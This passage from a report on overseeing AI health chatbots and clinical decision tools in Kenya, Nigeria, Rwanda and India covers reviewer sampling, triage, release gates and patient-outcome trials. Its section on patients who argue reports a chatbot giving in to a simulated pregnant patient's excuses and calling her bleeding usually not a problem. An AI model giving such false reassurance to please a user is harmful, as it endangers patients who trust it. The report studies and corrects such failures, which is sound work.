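The cost rises in proportion to the number of languages because a good result in one language is weak evidence of a good result in another. If a programme spread 598 answers across ten languages, it would review only about 60 in each. In a language where 1% of answers contained a critical error, a reviewer who catches half of such errors would have only about a one in four chance of reporting any. The cost figures for ten languages are probably too low, since they assume the same fee for each. CHCF puts the price of professional translation in California at $0.10 to $0.30 a word, depending partly on the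 language.

Rare errors are expensive to find, but they matter on a large service. If 0.1% of answers contained a critical error, a Rwandan service answering 60,000 questions a day would send out 60 such answers daily. If reviewers read a sample of 598 out of about 1.2 million answers a month, nearly all the bad ones would still reach health workers unreviewed. A programme can use sampling to learn that it needs to repair or stop a service, but it needs other safeguards to protect individual patients.

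The result also applies only to the kinds of message in the sample. If 7% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 598 will include about 42 urgent ones, far too few to learn much about missed emergencies. The programme therefore has to draw a separate sample of messages that mention possible danger signs. It should search for these using patients' own expressions, because a search of the English translations would miss the mistranslated ones.

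A live project with AI-written clinical notes suggests how much reviewing clinicians will tolerate. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used the software for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. If those 356 notes were a random sample and the physicians missed no errors, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one instance of an error that occurs in 1% of notes. If they missed half of the instances, the chance would be 83%.

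### Measuring how much reviewers miss

These calculations depend heavily on *s*, which few programmes know. A programme can estimate it by planting errors, for example by changing "go to hospital now" to "go to hospital if it gets worse" in some of the Hausa replies, and counting how many the reviewers catch. A bilingual clinician has to write the errors, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

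Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because a reviewer who knows about them has a reason to keep looking after fifty good replies. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft documents, found that they checked about 70% of the drafted text on average. Those who trusted the software more checked less thoroughly, and those who had seen it make errors checked more thoroughly.

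Another way to estimate how many errors reviewers catch is to have two people read the same answers separately. Suppose one reports ten critical errors and the other reports eight, with six in common. The first caught six of the second's eight, which suggests a catch rate of 75%, and the second caught six of the first's ten, which suggests 60%. Both figures are probably too high, because errors subtle enough for both readers to miss aren't counted.

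Adding a second reader is an inefficient way to find more errors, however. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch three-quarters, but each has to read 398 answers. That makes 796 readings, compared with 598 for one reviewer working alone. It makes sense to have two reviewers read part of the sample to estimate *s*, and one reviewer read each remaining answer.

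### Who can do the reading

Rwanda is a favourable case because nearly everyone speaks Kinyarwanda and many clinicians also work in English. Bilingual clinicians are scarcer elsewhere. *HealMed* took two years and 23 medical experts to cover nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu, but none of the institutions it lists for those experts is in Africa. *HealMed* reports that clinicians' workloads made them hard to recruit, so some languages had no human evaluation.

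Rich health systems also run short of interpreters. CHCF reports that Contra Costa Health in California employs 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages, but that some patients have arrived in its emergency and labour wards speaking languages that neither its staff nor its telephone service could cover. A few patients who need a lot of help can also suddenly raise demand for a rare language, and that demand can then disappear, so it is difficult to keep a reviewer on staff.

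Nurses who read the language are the obvious first choice as reviewers. They know which symptoms are urgent, and in Rwanda they cost less than half as much per question as the linguists, though the two groups did different tasks. A nurse could read the whole sample and refer only the doubtful answers, perhaps one in ten, to a doctor, who costs more.

Where no clinician reads the language, a programme can have a lay native speaker report what is in the messages and a clinician who knows only English decide whether the advice is safe. The raters in the Indian Samiksha project were also lay native speakers, but they judged the answers without a clinician.

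For the woman with the headache and blurred vision, the lay reviewer listens to her recording and writes down in English what she says is wrong. He then reads the Hausa reply and writes down the instructions in it, including any timing. He should do this before he sees any machine translation, or he may simply approve the translation. The clinician reads his version and sees at once that "rest, and go to hospital if the pain has not gone by morning" is the wrong advice for that patient.

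A lay reviewer may not know which details matter. If he writes "headache and tired eyes", the clinician misses the danger sign. Untrained interpreters make the same kind of mistake, but this reviewer can replay the recording and take his time. The programme can ask him to translate symptoms, doses and times word for word, and to note any expression that has no exact English equivalent. The clinician should be able to ask him questions before deciding.

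Research on translation gives some support for dividing the work. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how professional translators and experts in language technology corrected machine translations of specialised texts. The translators left more errors of language and terminology, while the experts conveyed the content less accurately. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that people who know the subject may not be careful about the original, and that a careful translator may still get the terms wrong.

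Even a fluent clinician may misjudge how a patient will understand a reply. A Thai clinician told the *HealMed* researchers that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so the English ones are clearer. That is true for doctors, but a pregnant woman who has never seen the English term may need a plain description in Thai. A lay reader will notice this, so a lay reader paired with a clinician could sometimes be better than a bilingual clinician at catching wrong wording. The pair would probably be worse at catching medical errors that a clumsy summary obscures.

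A linguist and a doctor working as a pair also cost more than a bilingual doctor, where one is available. At Rwandan rates, the linguist would earn $1.13 for the question and perhaps as much again for the reply, and the doctor would earn about $1.53 for judging it, for a total of about $3.79. A bilingual doctor could do the whole job for $1.53. The pair is worth paying for in languages that have no such doctor, but a programme would first need to compare its judgements on a few hundred exchanges with those of at least one or two clinicians who speak the language, perhaps working from abroad.

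Many clinics already employ suitable people in other jobs. Asian Health Services in Oakland, another of CHCF's examples, serves patients in 14 languages with 25 to 30 multilingual staff, who provide language support alongside their main work and check all AI translations. This is cheaper than hiring reviewers, but the clinic still needs to count the review hours as paid work. If staff review translations unpaid at the end of a shift, they will probably catch fewer errors.

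### Privacy and independence

Reviewers read intimate messages, and in a small language community they may know the person who sent them. A cousin could recognise the voice of a woman asking about contraception. Removing names helps with text, and Brewster and colleagues did this before sending their instructions to translators. But whoever removes names from Hausa messages has to read Hausa, so at least one speaker sees the original. Voice recordings are harder to disguise, and a typed transcript may already contain the errors the reviewer is supposed to find.

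A programme can lower the risk by using reviewers from another district, though they may know less of the local dialect. It can also have them listen on a secure system that blocks downloads. The Rwandan researchers publicly released only the graded subset of their questions. The rest is held in a secure environment run by the country's health agency, and researchers can apply for access.

Reviewers also need some independence from the company whose product they check. In Los Angeles, interpreters judged more than 99% of the Spanish discharge summaries "medically acceptable" in an evaluation run by the vendor, Jaide Health. The interpreters may well have been right, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software would still want someone outside the company to choose the summaries and count the errors.

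Brewster and colleagues avoided this problem by hiring their linguist raters from a different company than the one that produced the translations. The overseer of a health chatbot can do something similar by drawing the random sample itself, paying the reviewers by the hour and receiving their corrections before the developer does. Hourly pay costs more when reviewers work slowly, but they earn nothing extra by passing a fluent answer without checking it. The developer should see the corrections soon afterwards, because it has to fix the errors, but it should not know in advance which answers the reviewers will read.

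## Limiting what the system may say and passing urgent cases to people

Few reviewers can read Hausa or Assamese, so some developers try to reduce the amount of text that needs review. A language model can phrase its advice about a severe headache in thousands of ways. If every woman with that symptom gets the same few sentences instead, a bilingual clinician can check them in an afternoon.

With these limits, the overseer needs to focus less on the replies and more on the software that selects them. If that software classifies an emergency message as a routine question, the patient won't get the emergency reply.

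### From message to reply

The maternal-health assistant that Jha and colleagues described in March 2026 is the best-documented example. It runs on a WhatsApp platform that gains 1,500 to 3,000 users a month in India.

The software first determines whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a woman who has given birth or a newborn. It uses the week of pregnancy if the platform has it, and otherwise looks for phrases such as "due date". If it finds none, it defaults to pregnancy. The stage matters because a fever of 102°F calls for same-day care in a pregnant woman but is an emergency in a baby a few days old.

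Triage then uses fixed rules to search for explicit phrases in six emergency categories, including heavy bleeding, fits and suicidal thoughts, and in four categories that need care the same day. To avoid reacting to "no heavy bleeding", a rule does not fire if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before the phrase. This can also block a rule that should fire, as when a woman writes "I have not slept, I have a severe headache and blurred vision".

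If no rule matches a message, a small program compares the message's meaning with 22 descriptions of emergencies. It treats a message with a similarity score of 0.50 or more as an emergency, and one with a score between 0.30 and 0.50 as a same-day case. The emergency reply tells the woman to seek care immediately and gives no other advice. It has separate versions for medical emergencies, mental health crises and domestic violence.

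For all other messages, the software searches the guidelines and gives the seven best passages to GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old. The model must label the message as an emergency, a same-day case or neither before it answers. If it chooses either of the first two labels, the software sends the experts' reply instead of the model's. Otherwise the model answers from the passages alone, and says so if they are not enough. It may not recommend prescriptions, name drug brands or discuss the sex of the fetus.

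The search does not always find a passage that directly answers the question. In a test of 100 questions, it ranked such a passage in the top five for 74% and in the top ten for 88%. So for between 12% and 26% of these questions, the seven passages contained no direct answer, and a model that followed its instructions would have had to reply that it did not know.

The limits also make answers less complete. An automated judge scored replies to 781 real questions on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. Adding the guidelines and the triage step to the plain model improved correctness from 1.52 to 1.39 but worsened completeness from 1.63 to 1.74.

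### What the assistant caught

To test the triage, medical partners wrote 150 patient profiles and decided how urgent each one was. The researchers turned the profiles into messages and tallied how the assistant handled them.

| | Urgent reply | Routine answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 emergencies | 78 | 12 |
| 60 other cases | 9 | 51 |

The system caught 78 of 90 real emergencies, a recall of 86.7%. Its alarms were correct 78 times out of 87, a precision of 89.7%. It raised an alarm for 9 of the 60 non-emergencies, a false alarm rate of 15%. The 78 emergencies it caught include some that the rules missed and the language model detected.

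Recall was 95.6% for immediate emergencies and 77.8% for same-day ones, which works out to 43 and 35 cases out of 45 each. With only 45 cases, the true figure for immediate emergencies could be from about 85% to 99%. The count also treats either kind of urgent reply as a success, so a woman having a fit would count as caught even if the assistant told her to see someone that day.

Emergencies made up 60% of this test. If they made up 1% of real messages, precision would fall to about 6%, with nearly 1,500 false alarms and 87 correct ones in every 10,000 messages. Real messages seem easier to sort than the test cases. Only 4 of the 781 real questions triggered an emergency reply, and the experts thought all four replies were appropriate. The routine cases in the test were probably closer to the borderline than most real ones.

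A small number of alarms does not show whether emergencies were missed, though. The experts checked the triage decision only for the 17 real questions that received a fixed reply, 13 of which the assistant had refused as off-topic. One of the 13 was a vague description of pain that could have been a crisis. The experts also rated 59 of the model's own answers. They found no serious safety problems, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%. They did find two serious factual errors. In one, the assistant suggested that slow fetal growth might be normal and did not stress that a clinician should check.

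### The most urgent message in the wrong language

The emergency replies existed only in English. A woman who asked in Assamese about iron-rich food would get an answer in Assamese, but if she wrote that she was bleeding heavily, she would get a reply in English, which she might not be able to read.

This takes little work to fix. The assistant has three emergency replies, one same-day reply and a few refusals, so adding Hindi and Assamese means translating perhaps 20 short texts. A bilingual clinician should check each one, and several women should explain its instructions in their own words. The programme also has to check the services each reply refers people to, because a crisis line is little use to an Assamese speaker if nobody who answers it speaks Assamese.

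### A detector that reads English

Making the danger-sign detector work in each language is harder. Jha and colleagues report a recall of 87% in English, 88% in Hindi and 87% in Assamese, but they do not give the number of messages in each language. The accuracy they report for each language is also higher than the 86% for all 150 cases, so the figures for each language must come from a different set of messages or a different version of the system. The researchers generated the test messages themselves, and patients may describe the same symptoms less clearly.

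The design is another reason for doubt, because all the example rules in the paper are in English and the software applies them to the message as the woman wrote it. Unless the system has Hindi and Assamese rules that the paper does not show, a woman who writes in Assamese script depends on the comparison with the 22 descriptions. According to one appendix, this comparison uses an English translation of her message, but according to another, translation happens after triage. If the first is right, the danger-sign check depends on translation, which the researchers avoided when searching the guidelines because it can distort symptoms and their severity.

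From 2018, triage software at Jacaranda Health, the Kenyan non-profit behind PROMPTS, put every text message through Google Translate and assessed the English version. Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, describe its replacement, which has read the original mixture of Swahili and English since June 2022. They took a model already trained on 100 languages and trained it further on 939,819 of the mothers' messages, so that it learned their abbreviations and slang. They then trained it on 107,714 messages that help desk staff had sorted into 58 categories, such as "bleeding abdomen". Each category has a risk score, and the riskiest messages go to the top of the queue. In early field tests, the new software was about 17% more accurate at predicting high-risk conditions.

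Help desk staff took nearly three years to produce those labels as part of their ordinary work. A new service in Assamese has no comparable labels. It could start by having nurses answer every question and sort the messages as they go, as PROMPTS did, before it lets software decide what is urgent.

A programme could also make detection depend less on language by sending every woman who reports a symptom a few fixed questions in her own language, such as "Is your sight blurred? Reply 1 for yes, 2 for no." A bilingual clinician checks the wording once, and the software only has to read a digit. Women with trivial concerns would find the questions tedious, and some would stop replying, so it probably makes sense to send them only when a message mentions pain, bleeding, fever or the baby's movements. The software would still have to recognise those words.

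### A judge that disagreed with Indian guidelines

Google's Gemini Pro, the automated judge that compared versions of the Indian assistant, at first agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked answers down for admitting uncertainty and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. It also treated advice from Indian guidelines as wrong when the advice differed from its training.

Jha and colleagues then gave the judge the passages the assistant had retrieved and asked it whether they supported each claim. They report that agreement improved substantially but give no new percentage. In a later comparison, the judge's correctness scores were about as close to the experts' average as the experts' scores were to one another.

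A judge that works this way will approve an answer based on a bad guideline. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which field workers put 374 questions to the chatbot for Indian community health workers. Nine answers were wrong, three of them because government documents were inconsistent, for instance about doses. Somebody has to find such conflicts before the documents go into the system. An English-speaking clinician can do much of that work if the guidelines exist in English.

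### PROMPTS: 18 nurses and 15,000 questions a day

PROMPTS began as a text message service for appointment reminders, and women started writing back. Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, published by one of the service's funders, describes it receiving 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. Software answered about 70% of these within minutes and passed the urgent or complicated ones to about a dozen nurses. By September 2026, according to NPR, there were 18 nurses for 15,000 questions a day in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two. When the software flags a message as possibly urgent, a nurse handles it instead of a model. The nurse reads the woman's earlier questions and can telephone her.

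The software flags 7% of messages, or 1,050 a day. If each nurse works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 work each day, with about 80 flagged messages each. That gives them six minutes per message if they do nothing else. If the software still passed on 30% of questions, they would have less than a minute and a half. A more cautious detector would catch more emergencies, but each extra alarm would leave less time for the women already waiting.

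Jacaranda's technology director told Hamilton that the software classified questions by type and urgency with 90% to 93% accuracy. That figure is weak evidence of how often the software misses emergencies. If 7% of messages are urgent, a program that labeled every message routine would miss all of the urgent ones and still be right about urgency 93% of the time.

PROMPTS also has running indicators that an overseer can follow without reading Swahili or Twi. Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, lists five: how long enrolment takes, how many women consent, how many outgoing messages arrive, how many questions the help desk clears, and how fast data moves between the parts of the system. In Ghana, response time rose from under 2 seconds to 45 seconds within a month, although nothing was offline. The software kept trying to process the records of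 about 5% of the mothers, which lacked a pregnancy status, and this slowed the service for everyone.

In 2024 Jacaranda's team noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months, repeating themselves because replies were slow. The model had low confidence in its answers and had passed the questions to the help desk, which could not keep up. Jacaranda retrained the model on more topics so that it could answer more questions itself. Waiting times fell, but nurses also saw fewer difficult questions.

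None of the five indicators would reveal an emergency that the software had treated as routine, because the system would record the message as answered. PROMPTS follows each reply with the question "Have we answered your question?", and a woman who has just read that her headache is normal may well say yes. Jacaranda's nurses also audit answers and could find such cases if the audits include unflagged messages.

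### ASHABot: when nobody answers

ASHABot, a chatbot that used GPT-4, escalated questions to people who already had another job. Ramjee and colleagues gave it to 20 community health workers in Rajasthan for 107 days in 2024. It answered in Hindi from documents that doctors had chosen. When it could not find an answer, it told the worker so and forwarded the question to the nurse-midwives who supervise such workers. Once at least three had replied, the software combined their answers and sent the result to the worker.

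The chatbot could not answer 264 questions, 16.4% of the clinical ones. It sent the 15 nurse-midwives 6,915 requests to take a question, and they accepted 1,491. Only 19 of the 264 questions got a combined answer, after an average of 59 hours, by which time the workers had usually found the answer some other way.

The nurse-midwives had reasonable explanations. Nobody paid them for the extra work, and some thought the questions too basic. Others did not want a record of what they didn't know. Many questions were hard to answer safely without asking a follow-up question, which the system did not allow. Nobody replied after 5 p.m. The questions concerned gaps in the documents, not emergencies, so the delay was probably harmless in most cases, but a woman with signs of pre-eclampsia cannot wait that long.

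Speech recognition errors made this harder. Spoken questions made up 27% of the workers' questions but 38% of those the chatbot forwarded. One nurse-midwife ignored a question about the tuberculosis vaccine BCG because the software had transcribed it as "BCC". When the software turned the Hindi word for weight into the word for a devotional song, the nurse-midwives could still answer because they also had the recording, but they disliked playing recordings in public.

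Two features of ASHABot are worth copying. First, the model receives both the Hindi text and an English translation. When one worker asked about a newborn's slow breathing, a possible danger sign, her words were transcribed as the baby's "slow mother-in-law", which differs by one nasal sound in Hindi. The model treated this as a likely error and answered the question about breathing. Second, the chatbot shows the worker its transcript whenever it fails to answer a spoken question. Because she speaks the language, she can see whether the transcript is wrong. Showing the transcript every time would be safer, since the chatbot can also give a confident answer to a wrongly transcribed question.

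The workers liked a chatbot that sometimes answered "I don't know", and they gradually stopped checking its other answers. A programme that relies on this reply as a safeguard should expect users to treat all other answers as reliable.

PROMPTS can pass urgent cases to people because it employs nurses to take them, day and night. A programme that cannot afford this can still send a fixed reply telling the woman to go to hospital, but nobody will call to check whether she went. Before launch, an overseer can test the arrangement by sending mock emergencies in each language at two in the morning and timing the responses.

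### Patients who argue

A woman who receives a fixed emergency reply may write back, "It has stopped now, can I wait until Thursday?" The triage in the Indian maternal-health assistant, as its developers describe it, checks one message at a time, so it may find no danger sign in her new message. The language model would then have to give an answer consistent with the experts' advice.

Simulated-patient tests published by Mittal and colleagues in October 2026 show how that can go wrong. Each patient combined a persona, such as a mother short of money, with a medical situation and a reason for avoiding the hospital. Local experts compared the personas with real conversations and corrected them until they seemed true to life. The Kenyan chatbot, a separate service from PROMPTS, first told one simulated patient, who was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding, to get care. When she said that the bleeding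 had followed sex and had stopped, it replied that this was usually not a problem.

After the developers' changes, the chatbot did not change its advice when a user gave six excuses in a row: there was only a little blood, it had nearly stopped, the trip might be wasted, nothing hurt, her partner was at work, and the internet called spotting common. Besides improving the model's instructions, the developers had to fix the rules that had ended conversations too early and send serious concerns to a queue for human staff. An assistant with fixed replies also needs memory, so that an emergency stays open until a person closes it.

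A chatbot that refuses to give false reassurance may still fail to recommend urgent care. In South Africa, a simulated parent described signs of meningitis in a child with an ear infection. The repaired chatbot refused seven times to say that the child could wait until morning, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether it gave in. But it never recommended anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

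Such tests suit overseers who do not know the language, because running a round takes only a WhatsApp number and a few hours. Bilingual experts check a few dozen scenarios instead of thousands of messages. But the results came from a company that sells the method, together with people from the chatbots' developers, and the same model played the patients and graded the replies. The set of scenarios also grew between rounds, so the before and after scores are only roughly comparable. In the Indian breathing programme, the chatbot wrongly admitted 4 of 18 people before the changes and 0 of 14 afterwards, but with so few cases the true rate after the changes could still be close to 20%.

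### Blocking a release over one missed danger sign

Developers can turn tests like these into a release gate, a set of checks that a new version must pass before patients use it. Hussein would let one missed danger sign block a release, and calls such gates "non-compensatory" because good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a critical failure. Hussein's example is an imaginary Somali voice service that follows up with patients after surgery. Hussein would have clinicians decide in advance what the service is for and which failures are critical, and proposes no universal threshold.

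A "no misses" rule is meaningful only if it sets the number of test cases. A system that misses 1% of emergencies has a 61% chance of passing a test of 50 emergency cases without a miss. If developers can choose the number, they have an incentive to test as few cases as possible.

A workable gate would probably have two parts. For clear danger signs, such as a fit, heavy bleeding, or a severe headache with blurred vision in pregnancy, clinicians would collect the ways people actually describe them in each language, and any miss would block the release until developers fixed it. For vaguer cases, the gate would set a maximum rate of missed emergencies and a minimum number of test messages. The Indian assistant's much lower recall for same-day cases suggests that a single rule for both would be either too lax or impossible to meet.

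Gates of this general kind already exist. *A Deployed Framework for Structured Clinical Extraction from Multi-Turn Health Conversations* (Gupta, Mbatuegwu and colleagues, 2027) describes one for four HIV programmes in South Africa and Zimbabwe that have served more than 170,000 people. A language model turns each conversation into a medical record, and every new version goes through 134 scenario tests several times. The two leading models had nearly the same average score, but one tended to leave out patients' HIV status. This gate mainly tests records rather than advice, so it shows that a programme can run such checks routinely, but it doesn't show that they prevent bad replies.

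When the team compared the automated reports with the records, it also found faults in the gate's own test instructions, its comparison rules and the model that wrote the reports. Correcting them did not change which model came out ahead. In a gate for Hausa replies, a similar fault could go unnoticed for months unless a Hausa speaker checked some of the passes as well as the failures.

The programmes keep a second model, from another company, for times when the first is unavailable. Twenty times in the tests, the backup recorded an HIV status that the conversation did not support, compared with once for the main model. A health service that plans to switch models during an outage needs to run the same danger-sign tests on the backup beforehand, in every language.

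## Judging the system by what happens to patients

A release gate tests a system on messages for which clinicians already know the right response. Once patients are using the system, overseers can also track what happens to them. An official who reads no Hausa can still interpret blood pressure readings and count the women who came back with the same complaint, who reached a hospital after the chatbot sent them there, or who died.

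Such counts also cover the whole chain, from speech recognition to the synthetic voice. They include a woman who arrives at the hospital too late because of a fault nobody thought to test for.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the quality of the advice, so researchers have to follow thousands of patients to see any effect. The largest studies come from Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi.

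### Better records at Penda Health

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for another year, see most of Penda's patients. As an officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The tool shows green if the model finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

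In an earlier version, officers had to press a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 records from 2024 in which officers had pressed it. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the records. Officers followed such advice at least partly in 58% of cases, but acted on only 22% of the opportunities to reduce a risk in their own plans. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice, and many of the recommendations rated most dangerous turned out to be matters of judgement.

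Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records without knowing which officers had the tool. After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

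The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. But when Penda telephoned patients eight days later, only 3.8% of those whose officers had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Either many of the errors had little effect within a week, or a single telephone question is too crude to detect their effect.

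The ratings should also be treated with caution. When two physicians rated the same record, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so raters may partly have rewarded them for writing more down. OpenAI funded the study and selected the raters, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

### A trial that found no clear benefit

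*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda facilities to work with or without the tool, enrolled patients between April and July 2025, and followed each patient for 14 days.

Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants followed up by phone on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

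Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds ratio, adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the result is compatible with effects ranging from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

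The trial is consistent with the first study. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records again preferred those from officers with the tool, and the odds that a record contained an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher for those officers. In both studies the records improved, but any change in patients' health was too small or uncertain to establish.

One explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. During the first study, Penda had also coached officers and shown them how they ranked, while the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

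Another explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the model's own text. Neither study can show how much of the improvement came from copied text.

### What the tool never heard

The notes at Penda were almost certainly in English, and most of the physicians who rated them in the first study were from outside Kenya. According to the 2024 audit, the model misread "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

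GPT-4o received only what the officer typed. Suppose the woman with the headache told an officer in Swahili that she could not see clearly, and the officer wrote "headache, 34 weeks pregnant". The model's input would not include her vision problem. The model might still help, because Penda instructed it to give a red alert when vital signs were missing. That alert might prompt the officer to measure her blood pressure, and a high reading would reveal the danger.

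The tool also depended on how much the officer wrote. Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 patient safety reports from the first study. In three, the tool could not have changed the outcome because the officer had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

The Penda studies therefore test advice to clinicians working from English notes. They do not test whether a model can understand a patient's Swahili or reply in it. Comparing the two groups would also not reveal misunderstandings between patients and officers, because these could occur equally often with and without the tool.

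### A second doctor who saw the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked more than the notes. They worked at two private clinics in Kano, a mainly Hausa-speaking city in northern Nigeria, from January to May 2025.

In each of 660 visits, a community health extension worker with a three-year diploma saw the patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. A physician then independently examined and treated the patient, so the model's advice could not affect the patient's care. The physician also compared the worker's two plans afterward, without being told which was revised.

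Because of a software fault, physicians initially always saw the unrevised plan first, so the researchers analysed ratings only from visits after they had corrected the fault. Three academic physicians also judged the plans for 59 patients from the written notes. The researchers chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the first plan as especially harmful or rated the two plans very differently.

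| Who judged the plans | Patients | With an error before the model's advice | With an error after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64% | 63% |
| On-site physicians, selected patients | 59 | 93% | 90% |
| Academic physicians, same selected patients | 59 | 63% | 48% |

Only the improvement that the academic physicians saw is too large to attribute to chance. The health workers also reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. An overseer with only the notes and the workers' opinions would have concluded that the tool was a clear success.

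The on-site physicians may not have been right in every case. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned high blood pressure, which the model often prompted workers to address. The academic physicians may have better appreciated the long-term benefit of treatment, or the on-site physicians may have known that it would not work for a particular patient.

Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on either group's opinion. The researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even if nobody had ordered one. After the model's advice, workers ordered fewer tests that came back negative for malaria, but more that came back negative for the other two conditions. The number of cases they missed did not fall significantly for any of the three.

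Workers added 27 anaemia tests on the model's advice, and one was positive. About 11% of patients in the wider screening had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would be expected to find about three cases. With so few tests the difference could be chance, but the result is no evidence that the model picked the right patients. The on-site physicians also failed to order tests for most of the patients with anaemia, which is a reason not to treat their judgement as the final word.

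Abaluck and colleagues then tested whether incomplete notes were the cause. They replaced each worker's description of the patient with the physician's, kept the worker's plan, and asked the model for advice again. Its recommendations about laboratory tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices, but its recommendations about medicines did not change significantly. Better notes therefore solved only a small part of the problem, at least with this model.

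The second consultation is the most useful part of the design for overseers who do not speak the patients' language. A physician who speaks Hausa can notice blurred vision that the health worker never wrote down and that a reviewer therefore could not find in the English notes.

### Two studies that begin with speech

Other researchers have begun testing systems that take spoken questions. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a free telephone line for health workers in Kano and Oyo, a mainly Yoruba-speaking state in the south-west. A worker with a basic phone asks a question aloud, and a language model answers by voice. PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the Penda trial, began recruiting patients in June 2025 and planned to include 100 workers and about 3,000 patient encounters. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) lists better patient outcomes and fewer unnecessary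 referrals among the aims. No results appear to have been published yet.

Medical experts were to read transcripts of the calls the same day. If the model had given unsafe advice, an expert would call the health worker, and the team would try to reach the patient. This is a sensible precaution, but it means good results would show only that the model works when experts correct its mistakes within hours, which few programmes could afford for every call. Some experts would also need to listen to the recordings, in case the transcripts were wrong.

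*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record 800 consultations by 100 community health workers in two Rwandan districts. Software transcribes the Kinyarwanda and translates it into English, and GPT-4 decides whether the patient needs a referral. The health worker treats the patient as usual and never sees GPT-4's decision, so the model does not affect the patient's care.

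Panels of Rwandan general practitioners judge the worker's decision and the model's twice, first from the transcript of the consultation and then with information about how the patient was doing 5 or 14 days later. The second judgement can expose a language error. If the panel reads the same faulty English transcript as the model, both may conclude that a woman with blurred vision can go home, and her condition on day 5 may show that this was wrong.

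Menon and colleagues also arranged for Kinyarwanda speakers to check a random 20% of the recordings against the transcripts, and set the error limit at 15%. A transcript within that limit could still lack a crucial "not". The study excludes emergencies and patients who speak neither Kinyarwanda nor English, so it will reveal little about the patients for whom a misunderstanding is most dangerous or most likely. Its results were due in December 2025 but do not appear to be out.

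### How outcomes can mislead

Return visits can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who got the medicine they wanted were presumably satisfied. A chatbot that wrongly told people to stay at home could also reduce clinic visits, and a programme that counted visits would record this as an improvement.

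Rare harms are difficult to detect even in a large trial. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths in the Penda trial to the tool. But finding no such harm in about 4,700 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 1 in 1,600. At that rate, Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year would lead to about 250 serious harms. The reviewers could also have missed a death that began with a misunderstood symptom if the misunderstanding never appeared in the record.

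A favourable average can hide harm to speakers of a smaller language. Suppose researchers randomly assign 20,000 patients to treatment with or without the tool, half to each, and one patient in ten speaks a minority language. Without the tool, treatment fails for 2% of patients in either language. With it, the failure rate falls to 1.3% among speakers of the main language but doubles to 4% among the others. The overall failure rate still falls, from 2% to about 1.6%.

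| Patients' language | Patients in each group | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
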